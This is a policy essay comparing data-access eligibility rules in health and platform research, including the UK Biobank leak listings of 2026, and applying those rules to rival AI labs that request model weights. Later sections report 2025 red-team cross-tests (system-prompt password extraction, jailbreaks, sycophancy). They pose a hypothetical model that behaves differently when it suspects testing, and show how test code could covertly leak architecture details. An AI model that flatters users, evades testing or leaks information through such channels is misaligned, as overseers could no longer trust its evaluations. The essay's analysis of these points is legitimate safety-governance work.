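The newsletter also referred only to applications, not to projects already under way. Yale's *UK Biobank* (2025), a guide for researchers, states that approved projects have at least three years and can apply for extensions. Under those terms, ReMark's project, approved in December 2022, could have continued until about December 2025 unless UK Biobank ended it early.

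medConfidential gives an example of a company that such a rule might miss. Flying Troika, on UK Biobank's list of approved projects by 2023, presented itself as an AI research laboratory and consulting service. Its website named finance and insurance first among its examples of work and claimed offices in 13 cities, misspelling two of them. medConfidential found that it had two employees and a registered address at a house in California. This does not prove that Flying Troika used participants' data for an insurer. But a check that only asks whether the applicant is an insurance company would not have raised the question.

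medConfidential was also unimpressed by how UK Biobank announced the change. It contrasts Collins's "angry denial" of any problem with a reversal "buried in a newsletter". The contrast is fair: UK Biobank published its rebuttal within a day of the Observer story, while the reversal got a short paragraph on page 19. But the newsletter was not the only place to find it. It directed readers to UK Biobank's access page, where Yale's guide found the ban in November 2025 under the heading "Controlling Access".

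The more serious doubt is whether the ban changed anything in practice. medConfidential raises this doubt but does not name an insurer that UK Biobank approved after the ban. Outsiders would have had trouble finding one at first because, according to medConfidential, UK Biobank kept approving projects but added no new ones to its public list from July 2024 until mid-2025. The ban took effect during that gap.

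## Rules that decide which organisations may apply, 2025–2026

UK Biobank's January 2025 ban on insurance companies left open questions about insurers' subsidiaries, suppliers and consultants. In March 2026 Our Future Health, a newer British volunteer study that aims to recruit up to five million adults, published a policy that answers some of them. The EU's European Health Data Space Regulation bans certain uses of health data, whoever the user is. The EU's Digital Services Act opens the internal data of large online platforms only to outside researchers who are independent of commercial interests.

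All these rules use an applicant's type or purpose as a guide to risk. The UK Biobank data that appeared for sale in April 2026 came from hospital projects that would probably have qualified under all of them.

### Our Future Health's four criteria

Our Future Health's *Eligible Organisations Policy* (2026) applies to every organisation with which a researcher has an affiliation, defined as any ongoing association. This includes employment, advisory roles, governance positions, consultancy and "significant financial interests". A professor who advises a reinsurer a few days a year is therefore affiliated with both the university and the reinsurer. Our Future Health does not specify how large a financial interest must be to count. Because an association must be ongoing, the definition also excludes future plans, such as a company the researcher intends to start after getting the results.

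Our Future Health requires each organisation to meet four criteria. First, it must be a recognised research organisation working on human health. Our Future Health looks for legal registration, a matching online presence, and a record of research or innovation. That record can include patents, clinical trials and regulatory submissions as well as academic papers, so a drug company should pass easily. Flying Troika, the two-person firm on UK Biobank's list of projects, might not pass. A new organisation can rely on its researchers' expertise instead of its own record. This is fair to startups, but a company with no history could qualify by hiring one respected scientist.

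The second criterion requires the organisation to use its findings to benefit public health, as the National Data Guardian defines public benefit. It concerns the project, so an insurer and a charity could meet it equally well.

The third criterion gives Our Future Health the most discretion. Under it, the programme refuses organisations that could bring it into disrepute or stigmatise its participants. The grounds for refusal include intentionally discriminatory research, and genetic research not aimed at understanding, preventing or treating disease. The genetics clause would have been useful against Heliospect, because a company that openly proposed to rank embryos by predicted IQ would be refused before anyone assessed its methods. A company that applied to study disease risk and later moved into embryo screening would gain access and keep it at least until its next review.

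The list also includes "malpractice, controversy or legal issues". An applicant can't tell from the policy how much controversy is too much. Read literally, it would exclude most large drug companies and a fair number of universities, which Our Future Health presumably does not intend. Where an organisation has had a data breach, staff from the access, ethics, public involvement and communications teams consider how serious it was, what the organisation did about it, how long ago it happened and how the public sees it. Because public perception counts, a famous company could do worse than a little-known one with the same record.

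Our Future Health's policy on tobacco is narrower than UK Biobank's old statement, which presumed against the whole industry. Our Future Health rules out research that endorses the recreational use of harmful substances. A cigarette company's study of lung cancer genes would not obviously do that, so if Our Future Health wanted to refuse it, it would probably have to do so on grounds of disrepute.

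Under the fourth criterion, organisations may not operate in places on the UK, EU or US sanctions lists, or in places that Our Future Health considers too risky.

### Researchers with more than one affiliation

Our Future Health assesses each of a researcher's affiliations separately. It approves the researcher if all the organisations are eligible and rejects the researcher if none are. If only some are eligible, it can approve the researcher and then judge each study by the organisation that leads it.

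The professor who advises a reinsurer would fall into the mixed group. A study led by the reinsurer would be ineligible, but the same study led by the university could go ahead. This is a reasonable compromise, because a rule against anyone with a paid advisory role would exclude many experienced researchers. But the applicants decide which organisation leads, and their choice is weak evidence of who will use the results. The reinsurer could let the university lead and still be the first to hear what the professor found.

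Our Future Health has two ways to stop this. It refuses any application that an insurer funds, and it reserves the right to reject a researcher who has one legally or ethically problematic affiliation, even if the others are fine. The funding rule would not clearly apply if the reinsurer paid for the professor's general advice and nothing towards the study. The right to reject could apply, but only if Our Future Health decided that working for a reinsurer is problematic in itself. The definition of affiliation is broad enough that the consultancy would be disclosed, but the rule about lead organisations may make it irrelevant.

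### Insurers and their research arms

Our Future Health's policy rules out applications "directly from or funded by insurance companies". This also excludes university teams with a grant from an insurer, a case UK Biobank's newsletter did not mention. It is still unclear whether the rule covers companies like ReMark and Lydia.ai, whose approval by UK Biobank caused the 2023 row. They sell to insurers, and a customer's payments are not necessarily funding for a study. Our Future Health could refuse them for lack of public benefit, but it would have to judge each application separately.

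There is an exception for legitimate research organisations affiliated to companies that offer insurance plans. In the United States, for example, some hospital groups run their own plans and also do medical research. A research arm of this kind may be eligible if it:

- is legally distinct from the company's insurance division;
- has a track record of research for public benefit;
- signs terms that limit the sharing of data within the parent organisation.

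Legal separation is the easiest of these to arrange, because a company can register a subsidiary in days. The track record is a better safeguard because it takes years to build. The limit on sharing data is weaker than it looks. According to Our Future Health's *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe*, researchers already work on the data in an enclave, and only effectively anonymised findings can leave it. An insurer's pricing department mostly needs findings, and the research arm could publish them.

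A promise that the parent insurer would not use the findings for pricing would address the use conflict more directly, though it would be hard to enforce. The exception is also in tension with the ban on insurers' funding, because a research arm often gets money from its parent. Our Future Health does not explain how much of that money would disqualify a research arm.

Ownership can change after approval. For example, an insurer might buy an eligible health-technology company whose study is already running. Our Future Health reviews organisations with active studies every year, and can do so sooner if new information comes to light, so it should eventually notice the takeover. But unless the company has to report the takeover at once, the insurer could own it for most of a year before the next scheduled review.

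### Banning uses instead of companies

The European Health Data Space Regulation, which entered into force in March 2025, avoids most of these questions about corporate structure. It will require hospitals, registries and many other holders across the EU to make health data available for uses other than treating the patient ("secondary use"). National public bodies will decide on applications. Approved users will work in secure enclaves and may take out only data that do not identify anyone.

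Anyone, including an insurer, may apply, but only for a permitted purpose. Article 53 permits scientific research that contributes to public health or to the quality and safety of care, including product development and the training of AI systems. It also permits teaching and the improvement of care. It reserves some other purposes, such as policy-making and official statistics, for public bodies.

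Article 54 prohibits using the data for advertising or marketing, or to develop harmful products such as tobacco. It also prohibits using the data to make decisions that harm a person or group, including decisions to exclude them from insurance or change their premiums.

Article 54's reference to groups is the most important difference from the British rules on insurers. After the 2014 scandal over hospital records, British officials gave assurances about individual premiums, whereas Article 54 appears to cover group pricing as well. It would also protect at least some of the people Metcalf and Sadowski call Population Z, whom an insurer sorts with a model built from other people's records. However, the wording leaves some room for an insurer to argue that the ban protects only people whose own data are in the dataset.

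Banning certain purposes also harms research less than banning certain companies. An insurer that wanted to study how to prevent heart attacks could apply under the Regulation, but not to UK Biobank or Our Future Health.

Enforcement will be harder, because the authorities can check whether an applicant is an insurer before releasing anything but can only discover a banned use afterwards. Insurers also keep their pricing models secret, and an investigator would have to show that a particular premium came from a particular dataset rather than from published research or the insurer's own claims data. Companies can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and excluded from access for up to five years, but these penalties will only deter a company that thinks it might be caught.

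The Regulation also requires users to publish their results within 18 months, so insurers that never accepted the conditions of a permit can still learn from the data.

Nobody yet knows how well the system will work. As adopted, most of the rules on secondary use apply from March 2029, and the rules for genetic data and research cohorts apply from March 2031. The rules do not bind British data holders such as UK Biobank.

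### Requiring independence from commerce

The EU's Digital Services Act has the strictest rule on commercial applicants. The Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give "vetted researchers" access to internal data. The access is for studying systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and for judging how well the companies deal with those risks.

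Article 40(8) requires researchers to be affiliated with a research organisation, be independent from commercial interests and disclose who funds the research. They must also be able to keep the data secure, show that they need it, and commit to publishing their results free of charge. In July 2025, the European Commission adopted a delegated act, a law that fills in the details, to set up the application procedure. A lead researcher submits evidence on these points through an online portal. Researchers have been able to apply since the end of October 2025.

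A "research organisation" can be a university, an institute or another body whose main goal is research. It must work on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that an EU country recognises. It does not qualify if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to its results. This rule is stricter than Our Future Health's exception for insurers' research arms, because it covers the parent company's access to results as well as data.

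The professor who advises a reinsurer would have more trouble under a rule like Article 40(8), which requires the researchers themselves to be independent, than under Our Future Health's policy, where the university's eligibility can be enough. It is less clear how independent researchers must be, because the Act sets no amount of consultancy income that would disqualify someone and treats funding as something to disclose rather than as a separate ground for refusal. A regulator could reasonably accept an advertising scholar who once advised a retailer and refuse one who currently advises the platform's main competitor.

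The Act also removes much of the decision-maker's conflict of interest, because a national regulator, rather than the platform, vets the researchers and issues the request for data. The regulator is the one in the country where the platform has its EU base. The platform can ask for changes to the request only if the platform does not have the data, or if access would create serious security problems or expose confidential information such as trade secrets.

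Applying the same rule to UK Biobank would have excluded the drug companies that paid for most of the exome sequencing and half of the main whole-genome project, and that can turn findings into medicines. The case for requiring commercial independence is much stronger when the research is meant to judge a company than when it is meant to produce a drug.

### What each type of rule misses

| Type of rule | What it catches | What it misses | How an applicant could get round it |
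|---|---|---|---|
| One test for all (UK Biobank before 2025) | Unqualified researchers and projects with no link to health | What a qualified applicant will do with the findings | Describe a pricing model as research into disease risk |
| Exclusion of a sector (UK Biobank since 2025, Our Future Health) | Insurers that apply in their own name and, at Our Future Health, those that fund others | Firms that serve insurers, and harmful projects from other sectors | Let a university lead, or apply through a separate research company |
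| Exclusion of a purpose (European Health Data Space) | Insurance pricing and marketing by any approved user, including a university | Use of published results by people who never applied | Conceal where a pricing model came from |
| Commercial independence (Digital Services Act) | Companies, and researchers with a commercial stake in the work | Political or personal motives, and careless academics | Support a friendly department with general donations, or hire its researchers afterwards |

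A holder can combine these rules, as Our Future Health does when it excludes a sector and also applies a public-benefit test. The main trade-off is between accuracy and effort. A purpose rule describes the harm much more accurately than a sector rule, but the holder has to keep monitoring use after it grants access. An administrator can usually apply a sector rule with a company register and a few questions about funding.

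Most of the workarounds use a respectable organisation, usually a university, as the official applicant. A holder that relaxes its checks for universities will make this easier.

### The listings of April 2026

On 14 April, an anonymous researcher alerted UK Biobank by email to a Xianyu listing for its data that its own monitoring had missed. According to UK Biobank's June report (2026), staff then reviewed more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone could download for free. Three seemed to offer participants' records, one of them for all 500,000 people.

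All three listings led back to approved hospital projects in China. Two involved misused accounts and came from the Second Xiangya Hospital and Tongji Hospital. The third remains unexplained. A screenshot in that listing showed identifiers that UK Biobank had issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the dataset Beijing Chao-Yang obtained from the seller matched a different project, led by Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. UK Biobank relied heavily on what the institutions told it and could not independently verify much of it.

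Probably none of the rules in the table would have stopped these projects. The applicants were research hospitals rather than insurers, their stated purpose was health research, and the report mentions no commercial backers. Whoever listed the data may well have wanted money, but people who work at public hospitals can have commercial motives too. UK Biobank says it does not know the sellers' motives.

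BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* reports that intelligence officials were already worried in 2025 because one in five successful applications came from China. A country ban could have excluded the hospitals, but it would also have excluded every honest Chinese researcher. Nor would it have stopped researchers from accidentally uploading participants' data to the code-sharing site GitHub. This had happened repeatedly, and UK Biobank had to send at least 80 legal takedown notices.

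Another tip-off alleged that MUMDATA, a Chinese platform that offers medical data analysis and training, was using participants' records without permission. UK Biobank could not match the informant's sample to a project, but it traced a screenshot in MUMDATA's training materials to a project at Soochow University. Whether MUMDATA handled or passed on the data more widely is unproven. If it did, it obtained the data without having to pass an eligibility check.

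Leaks are a problem for exclusion rules in general, because they make data available to organisations that the holder has refused. An insurer could not lawfully buy a stolen copy, and most would have too much to lose by trying, but the January 2025 ban controls only one way of getting the data.

UK Biobank banned the Second Xiangya Hospital, which is part of Central South University, but the university has its own approved projects. UK Biobank said it would ask the university for assurances that the hospital had done what was required. A holder has to decide how far responsibility extends through a large institution, and the same question arises when an insurer has a research arm.

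Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that the main concern is the unauthorised movement of data after approval, not commercial involvement or international collaboration as such. Inoue wants holders to supervise users throughout a project as well as reviewing them at the start. That is the right lesson from the listings, but it does not settle the dispute over insurers. Even if ReMark had kept every record secure and followed its approved plan exactly, many participants would still have objected to what its clients might do with the results.

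### How participants reacted

By 22 May, 158 of the about 425,000 participants whom UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing because of the incident. Another 109 had asked about withdrawing but had not yet decided. UK Biobank attributes 31 confirmed withdrawals to earlier news reports about insurers' access, and 166 to earlier reports about researchers in China.

These numbers are very small, and the insurance story seems to have done less immediate damage to the study than the surveys might have predicted. The comparison is imperfect, because UK Biobank wrote to every participant it could reach in 2026, while people had to come across the earlier stories in the news. Withdrawal is also a drastic way to object. Someone who dislikes insurers using their data but wants to help cancer research may stay in because leaving would end both uses.

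### Data that institutions still hold

The listings involved data taken from UK Biobank's online platform, but UK Biobank had let about 1,500 institutions download much more participant data before the rules changed in 2024. About 700 institutions whose contracts have ended have not confirmed that they deleted their copies. Around 200 institutions have exemptions that still allow downloads, typically until the end of 2026.

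UK Biobank also counts by project. About 3,000 ongoing projects held downloaded data in mid-2024. About 1,200 of them were still running in April 2026, and the last should end by April 2027. The two sets of figures overlap, so adding them would be misleading.

Some institutions that have not confirmed deletion may have deleted the data and ignored the emails, but UK Biobank cannot tell which. It also does not say how many of the 700 are companies. The ban on insurers is therefore incomplete, however it is worded, because a firm that would now be ineligible could have downloaded data years ago and kept them.

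UK Biobank is better placed to enforce deletion than HSCIC was in 2014, when the reinsurer SCOR could refuse to delete the hospital records it held early. UK Biobank's contract requires deletion when a project ends, that duty outlasts the contract, and UK Biobank has the right to audit. The report recommends using these powers, starting with the riskiest cases. An audit can find a forgotten folder on a university server, but it is unlikely to find a hidden copy.

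### The access review and the changes since June

The fourth of the report's nine recommendations is an end-to-end review of how UK Biobank grants access. The review is to identify where UK Biobank relies on technical controls and where it relies only on policy or contracts, and to consider tougher sanctions for researchers. The report acknowledges a risk that UK Biobank approves institutions it should refuse, but it gives no example and does not discuss whether companies should face different terms from universities. Its summary of the access checks lists an organisation's research record and sanctions status but leaves out the ban on insurers.

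BioNews overstates the independence of the committee behind the report. All five members chaired or sat on UK Biobank's own committees, and the secretary was UK Biobank's general counsel. One member chaired the Access Committee, whose procedures are now under review. The reporting committee did hire an outside risk expert, and it criticised UK Biobank for telling its board and participants too late. The access review would be more convincing if outsiders led it, but the recommendation is only for external help "as may be required".

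In April, the Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data* (2026) announced an investigation into whether there had been a serious breach of UK Biobank's ethics approval. The approval was due for review that month, but UK Biobank had requested and received a six-month extension. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) summarises the main expectations in the government's July guidance as secure environments, controls on international access and security measures based on the Five Safes. A data holder could meet all of these while treating companies and universities alike.

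UK Biobank's application page still invites academic, charity, government and commercial organisations to apply for health-related research in the public interest. Its treatment of institutions that already have access has changed most. Announcing the phased reopening, Collins said that only researchers and institutions that had met all their obligations on training, annual reports and data deletion would regain access. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* adds two conditions outside applicants' control. Outside experts must confirm that the platform is secure, and the public bodies that supply health records must give their approval. According to Caixin, Collins reported on 22 October that an independent security firm had confirmed the platform's security and that UK Biobank was waiting for the approvals.

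The compliance condition is in effect a new eligibility rule, based on an institution's behaviour rather than its type. It gives the 700 institutions that have not confirmed deletion a strong reason to reply if they want to use the data again. It may disadvantage large universities, where one retired professor who does not answer emails could delay everyone else. It gives no incentive to comply to a company that already has its copy and does not plan to apply again.

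## Competing AI laboratories as applicants for model weights

An AI developer has a competitor conflict when a rival laboratory applies to study its model's weights, because it could lose customers to whatever the rival builds next. It also has a decision-maker conflict, because it rules on the application and can refuse the rival for commercial reasons while citing security. UK Biobank doesn't have the competitor conflict when a drug company applies for its data, since it sells no medicines and charges applicants only enough to cover its costs.

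Outsiders will struggle to tell whether a developer refused a competitor for security or commercial reasons, partly because the security reasons are often sound. A developer cannot recall a copy of its weights once it has shared them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the same argument against publishing weights, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Critics reply that companies with closed models also benefit commercially when open ones come under scrutiny, which can be true even if the security argument is sound.

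One way to test a refusal is to ask whether the developer would give the same access, under the same protections, to an equally skilled team that sells nothing. In its account of external testing, OpenAI says it gave outside organisations early versions of its models, versions with fewer safeguards and, in several cases, the models' written reasoning. If a developer gives a non-profit tester all this and a rival only the public interface, it is probably worried about competition rather than security, though competition can be a legitimate concern.

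### What OpenAI and Anthropic let each other test in 2025

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already on sale. The companies gave each other access through programming interfaces (APIs), so neither needed the other's weights.

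Both companies relaxed some "model-external" safeguards (controls outside the model itself) that would have interfered with the tests. TechBriefly (2025) describes the models as versions with fewer safeguards, but they kept their trained-in refusals, unlike the "helpful-only" versions that some evaluators receive. OpenAI tested how well those refusals held up.

In one test, OpenAI put a secret password in each model's hidden instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores. Claude was worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round a model's refusals, though in one scenario it matched o3 after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. On difficult factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up.

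Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models but worried that people could misuse GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Every model except o3 flattered users to some degree.

A rival has a findings conflict, because it gains if the other company's model looks unsafe. OpenAI's report shows little sign of this, as it includes several results where Claude matched or beat OpenAI's own models. Anthropic was about to publish its own findings on OpenAI, which may have encouraged fairness. But the comparison was uneven because some of OpenAI's prompts came from people attacking particular models, and OpenAI then replayed them on others. Claude may have looked strong on these partly because nobody had searched for its weak points. OpenAI acknowledged this and warned against sweeping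 conclusions.

*OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* (Zeff, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to find blind spots in each other's internal testing. OpenAI found Anthropic's tests on subjects such as whistleblowing useful, and considered them more specialised than its own research agenda. The exercise did not cover GPT-5, which OpenAI had launched by the time the reports came out on 27 August. Neither company had a chance to warn about a model before the public could use it.

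### Terms against building competitors

In late July 2025, about a month before the reports came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from reverse engineering its models or using them to develop competing products, and OpenAI similarly forbids using its models' outputs to build competing models. Anthropic objected that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, before the launch of GPT-5. The Decoder, citing WIRED, reported that OpenAI had also connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, said the cut-off was unrelated to the joint tests.

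Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for "benchmarking and safety evaluations", which is the kind of purpose limitation UK Biobank uses. But the same work can serve both safety evaluation and product development. OpenAI's comparisons reportedly covered coding, creative writing, and how Claude handled prompts about self-harm and child sexual abuse material. A company could use the responses to these safety prompts to check a rival's safety, to improve its own model's refusals, or both. Anthropic could see which prompts OpenAI sent but not what OpenAI's engineers did with the answers.

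Improving refusals is also product development, of a kind the public should probably want. A strict reading of the no-competitor terms would stop a laboratory from copying a rival's better safeguards.

### The agreement that fell through in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic later discussed a more formal exchange, which The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported in September 2026. According to a Chinese summary of that story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the two companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year. Each would have tested the other's commercial models through an API and promised not to keep the other's data. The draft excluded unreleased models, and nothing in the summary suggests that either company offered its weights.

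The companies then dropped the agreement, and their reasons are not public. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, suggests two obstacles: a tester learns about its rival's capabilities, safeguards and failures, and revealing them has an immediate commercial cost while the safety benefit is spread across everyone.

The other is legal liability. If a rival warns a company in writing about a danger and the company releases the model anyway, people harmed by the model could use the warning in court. The first company to accept such tests takes on a legal risk that others avoid, and Ehsan concludes that only a rule for every company would last. This is plausible, but the 2025 exchange weakens it a little, since both companies accepted public criticism of their models without any rule requiring it. Those models were already on sale, so the warnings came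 too late to affect the decision to release them.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wants rival developers to test each other's models before release. He raised the idea in July 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*) and went further at a conference in September. Under the later version, developers, including leading Chinese companies, would give competitors early access to their models and testing tools, and a competitor that found a problem would raise the alarm (澎湃新闻, *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾*, 2026). Musk argued that companies could do this immediately, without waiting for a new regulator.

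The best argument for Musk's plan is that a competitor wants to find faults, whereas a tester who hopes for more work from the developer may not. But a competitor also gains from a false alarm that delays a launch. Someone without a stake would have to check serious warnings, so the plan would still need part of the institution Musk hopes to do without. As far as public records show, no laboratories had repeated the 2025 exchange by early December 2026.

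### What a rival could learn inside an enclave

All of these exchanges and proposals concern use of a model rather than access to its weights. A rival's researchers could learn much more from the weights, even inside a secure enclave.

A competing laboratory that obtained a model's weights could see its architecture almost immediately. The number and dimensions of the blocks in which the weights are stored show how many layers the model has, how wide they are and whether it divides its computation among specialised sub-networks. Laboratories spend heavily on experiments to choose between such designs, so knowing which one a successful model uses could save a rival a lot of computing.

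Training choices are harder to recover, because the weights don't record how they were trained. But if the developer provided versions from before and after the final stages of training, researchers could compare them to see what those stages changed. They might also get the earlier version to reproduce passages from its training text. A developer that wants to protect its methods should therefore provide only the version the study needs.

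Researchers could also collect outputs for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. At each step, a language model gives every possible next word a probability. The training adjusts the new model to make this number smaller:

$$L = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the original model's probability for word *i*, and $q_i$ is the new model's. Someone with the weights can see the probability of every possible word at each step, and so learns more from each answer than a customer who sees only the words the model chose.

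A limit on how much data can leave the enclave could stop anyone from taking the weights but still let through enough text to train a competing model. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take up 1,000 gigabytes. A million answers of 1,000 words each, at about six bytes a word, would take up only 6 gigabytes. The architecture would fit in a short note or in somebody's memory. The output check therefore has to cover the content of what leaves as well as the amount.

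Distillation is a weaker reason for refusing weights than for limiting outputs, because a company can distil a model as an ordinary customer, without access to its weights. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists tighter controls on distillation among the measures Amodei called for in July. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that on 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. None of the companies would have needed an approved research project to do this. A rival working inside an enclave, with named researchers and a log of every query, would be much easier to monitor than a customer using many accounts.

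### Competition law on refusing and cooperating

A developer that refuses to share its model weights with a rival is probably not breaking competition law in most cases. In the United States, companies are generally free to choose whom they deal with, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that even a monopolist usually has no duty to help its competitors. EU law can be stricter with dominant companies. Under the test in the *Bronner* case (1998), a refusal can be illegal if access is indispensable for competing, the refusal would eliminate competition and the company has no objective justification. Several companies have built frontier models without seeing each other's weights, so a rival would have trouble showing that access is indispensable.

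These rules protect competition, not the checking of safety claims. A rival could lose its case because it can sell its own models without the weights, even if its researchers were right about a danger.

American antitrust law could discourage a developer from giving a rival even temporary access to model weights. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a ski company that had sold a joint ticket with a smaller competitor for years and then stopped. In *Trinko*, the court described that case as close to the limit of liability, so it is unlikely to apply to a pilot test. But a cautious lawyer might still advise a developer that never giving a rival access is safer than giving it and later withdrawing it. A contract with a fixed end date would reduce that worry.

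Developers that agreed with each other to refuse a particular rival, or on when to release models, would face more legal risk than a developer acting alone. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which reduced the value of paid subscriptions, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Most of the alleged coordination took place in public. On 12 September, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slowdown, and the heads of the other three companies responded favourably the same day.

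Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding by itself to slow down, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. On the plaintiffs' theory, a laboratory could read a rival's criticism and postpone its model. An agreement that neither company would release a model without the other's approval would look much more like the conduct they are suing over. In a mutual test, the rival should therefore be able to report problems, but the developer should decide whether to release the model.

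The companies disagree about whether they need legal protection. Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government mediated discussions between laboratories "or at least" enabled them. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. He compared this to airlines cooperating on safety (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026)). Amodei and Lehane may have had different activities in mind. Sharing test results seems fairly safe under existing law, while jointly slowing development is what led to the lawsuit.

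Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. By mid-September it was reportedly part of the annual defence bill. An exemption like this might cover the results of studying a rival's weights. It would remove one excuse for refusing such a study, but a developer could still refuse.

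### A rival asks to check a safety claim

In a hypothetical case, a developer announces that its new model behaves no worse when it believes nobody is testing it. Its researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activations that appears when the model suspects a test. They suppressed the pattern, ran the tests again and saw no increase in bad behaviour. A rival laboratory's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, thinks the researchers found only part of the pattern and asks for the weights so that it can look for the rest.

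No frontier developer has published rules for handling a competing laboratory's request for model weights. The table applies the four types of rule from health and platform data to such a request.

| Rule borrowed | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One test for all applicants | Probably approved | The team is qualified, and the public benefits from knowing whether the claim is true |
| Exclusion of a sector, here rival laboratories | Refused | The team's employer competes with the developer |
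| Exclusion of a purpose, here building a competing model | Approved with conditions | Checking a safety claim is a permitted use |
| Commercial independence | Refused | The team works for a company with a stake in the answer |

The single test is the most generous because it was written for a holder with no product to protect, but UK Biobank would not automatically have given the team everything it requested. It asks applicants which tier of data they need, and this team needs to read and change activations while the model runs. The developer could allow this without giving anyone a copy of the weights.

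A ban on sharing model weights with rivals has to define who counts as a rival. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, has an investment in Anthropic on which it booked a $3.2 billion gain, and runs its own AI division. Either developer could classify Microsoft as an investor or a competitor. A ban that used Our Future Health's broad definition of affiliation would cover a professor who advises a rival laboratory, but it would also exclude many of the academics who understand frontier models best.

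The purpose rule would be even harder to enforce here than against an insurer. If the rival's next model used a similar design, the developer would have to prove that the idea came from the enclave and not from a published paper, a new employee or the rival's own experiments. That would be difficult because AI researchers move between companies and read the same papers, and the rival itself might not know where the idea came from.

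A requirement of commercial independence would exclude a rival laboratory and admit a university team without industry funding. That is a good outcome if such a team exists and can do the work. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act also leaves the decision to a regulator. Doing the same for model weights would prevent the developer from rejecting the university team merely because the team is likely to disagree with it.

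### Ways to let the rival in, or keep it out

The developer could refuse all rivals and still have someone else check its claim. This protects its secrets best and is easy to administer. But it excludes some of the people most able to find a mistake and most willing to publish it, because they work at rival laboratories.

The developer could also admit the rival's team on condition that its members do no product work for a period afterwards. Companies planning a merger use similar "clean teams" to examine each other's confidential information. Charnock and colleagues recommend supervising outside evaluators in a developer's offices, physically separating them from unrelated work and limiting what they can take away. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors. The developer could apply all of these measures to a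 rival's team.

Such safeguards would work less well for a rival laboratory, because its researchers, unlike independent evaluators, return to colleagues who build frontier models. A researcher who only says "I wouldn't bother with that experiment" could save the laboratory months of work. The developer cannot monitor such conversations, and the rival's managers still control the researchers' pay and careers. It is also unclear how long the restriction should last. After a year, the details of one model's design might no longer be valuable, but a training method that its successors still use would be. Few good interpretability researchers would want to spend that year away from their main work to check one claim.

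The rival could instead write the test and have a neutral third party run it. The developer and the rival would first agree on what result would contradict the claim. The rival would then develop its code on an openly available model. The third party would inspect the code, run it on the developer's weights in an enclave, and release only the agreed results to both sides at once. Google's trial with AVERI protected the tester's prompts and the developer's weights in a similar way, although its tests were much simpler.

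The inspection is essential because even yes-or-no answers can reveal confidential information. If a model has at most 128 layers, seven such answers can reveal the exact number, since $2^7 = 128$. Code presented as seven safety tests could therefore report the layer count instead. The third party needs people who can recognise such code, and it should limit how many times the rival may change the code and try again.

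That limit is a problem for interpretability research, in which researchers usually examine something odd and then decide what to look at next. A fixed test can show that the developer missed a pattern the rival already suspected, but it is much less likely to find one that nobody had thought of. The third party's own researchers could explore further inside the enclave on the rival's advice, but they would have to describe their findings without revealing how the model is built.

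The third party also has to be neutral towards both companies. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an industry-funded body under federal oversight that would test models before release. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies now plan to create a standards body themselves, without government oversight, by early 2027. If that body ran the test, a fourth laboratory's competitors would decide what it could learn. External auditors are another candidate. Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* reported on 6 December that leading AI companies had agreed to hire some by the end of the month. An auditor that one developer pays may not be neutral when a rival disputes that developer's claims.

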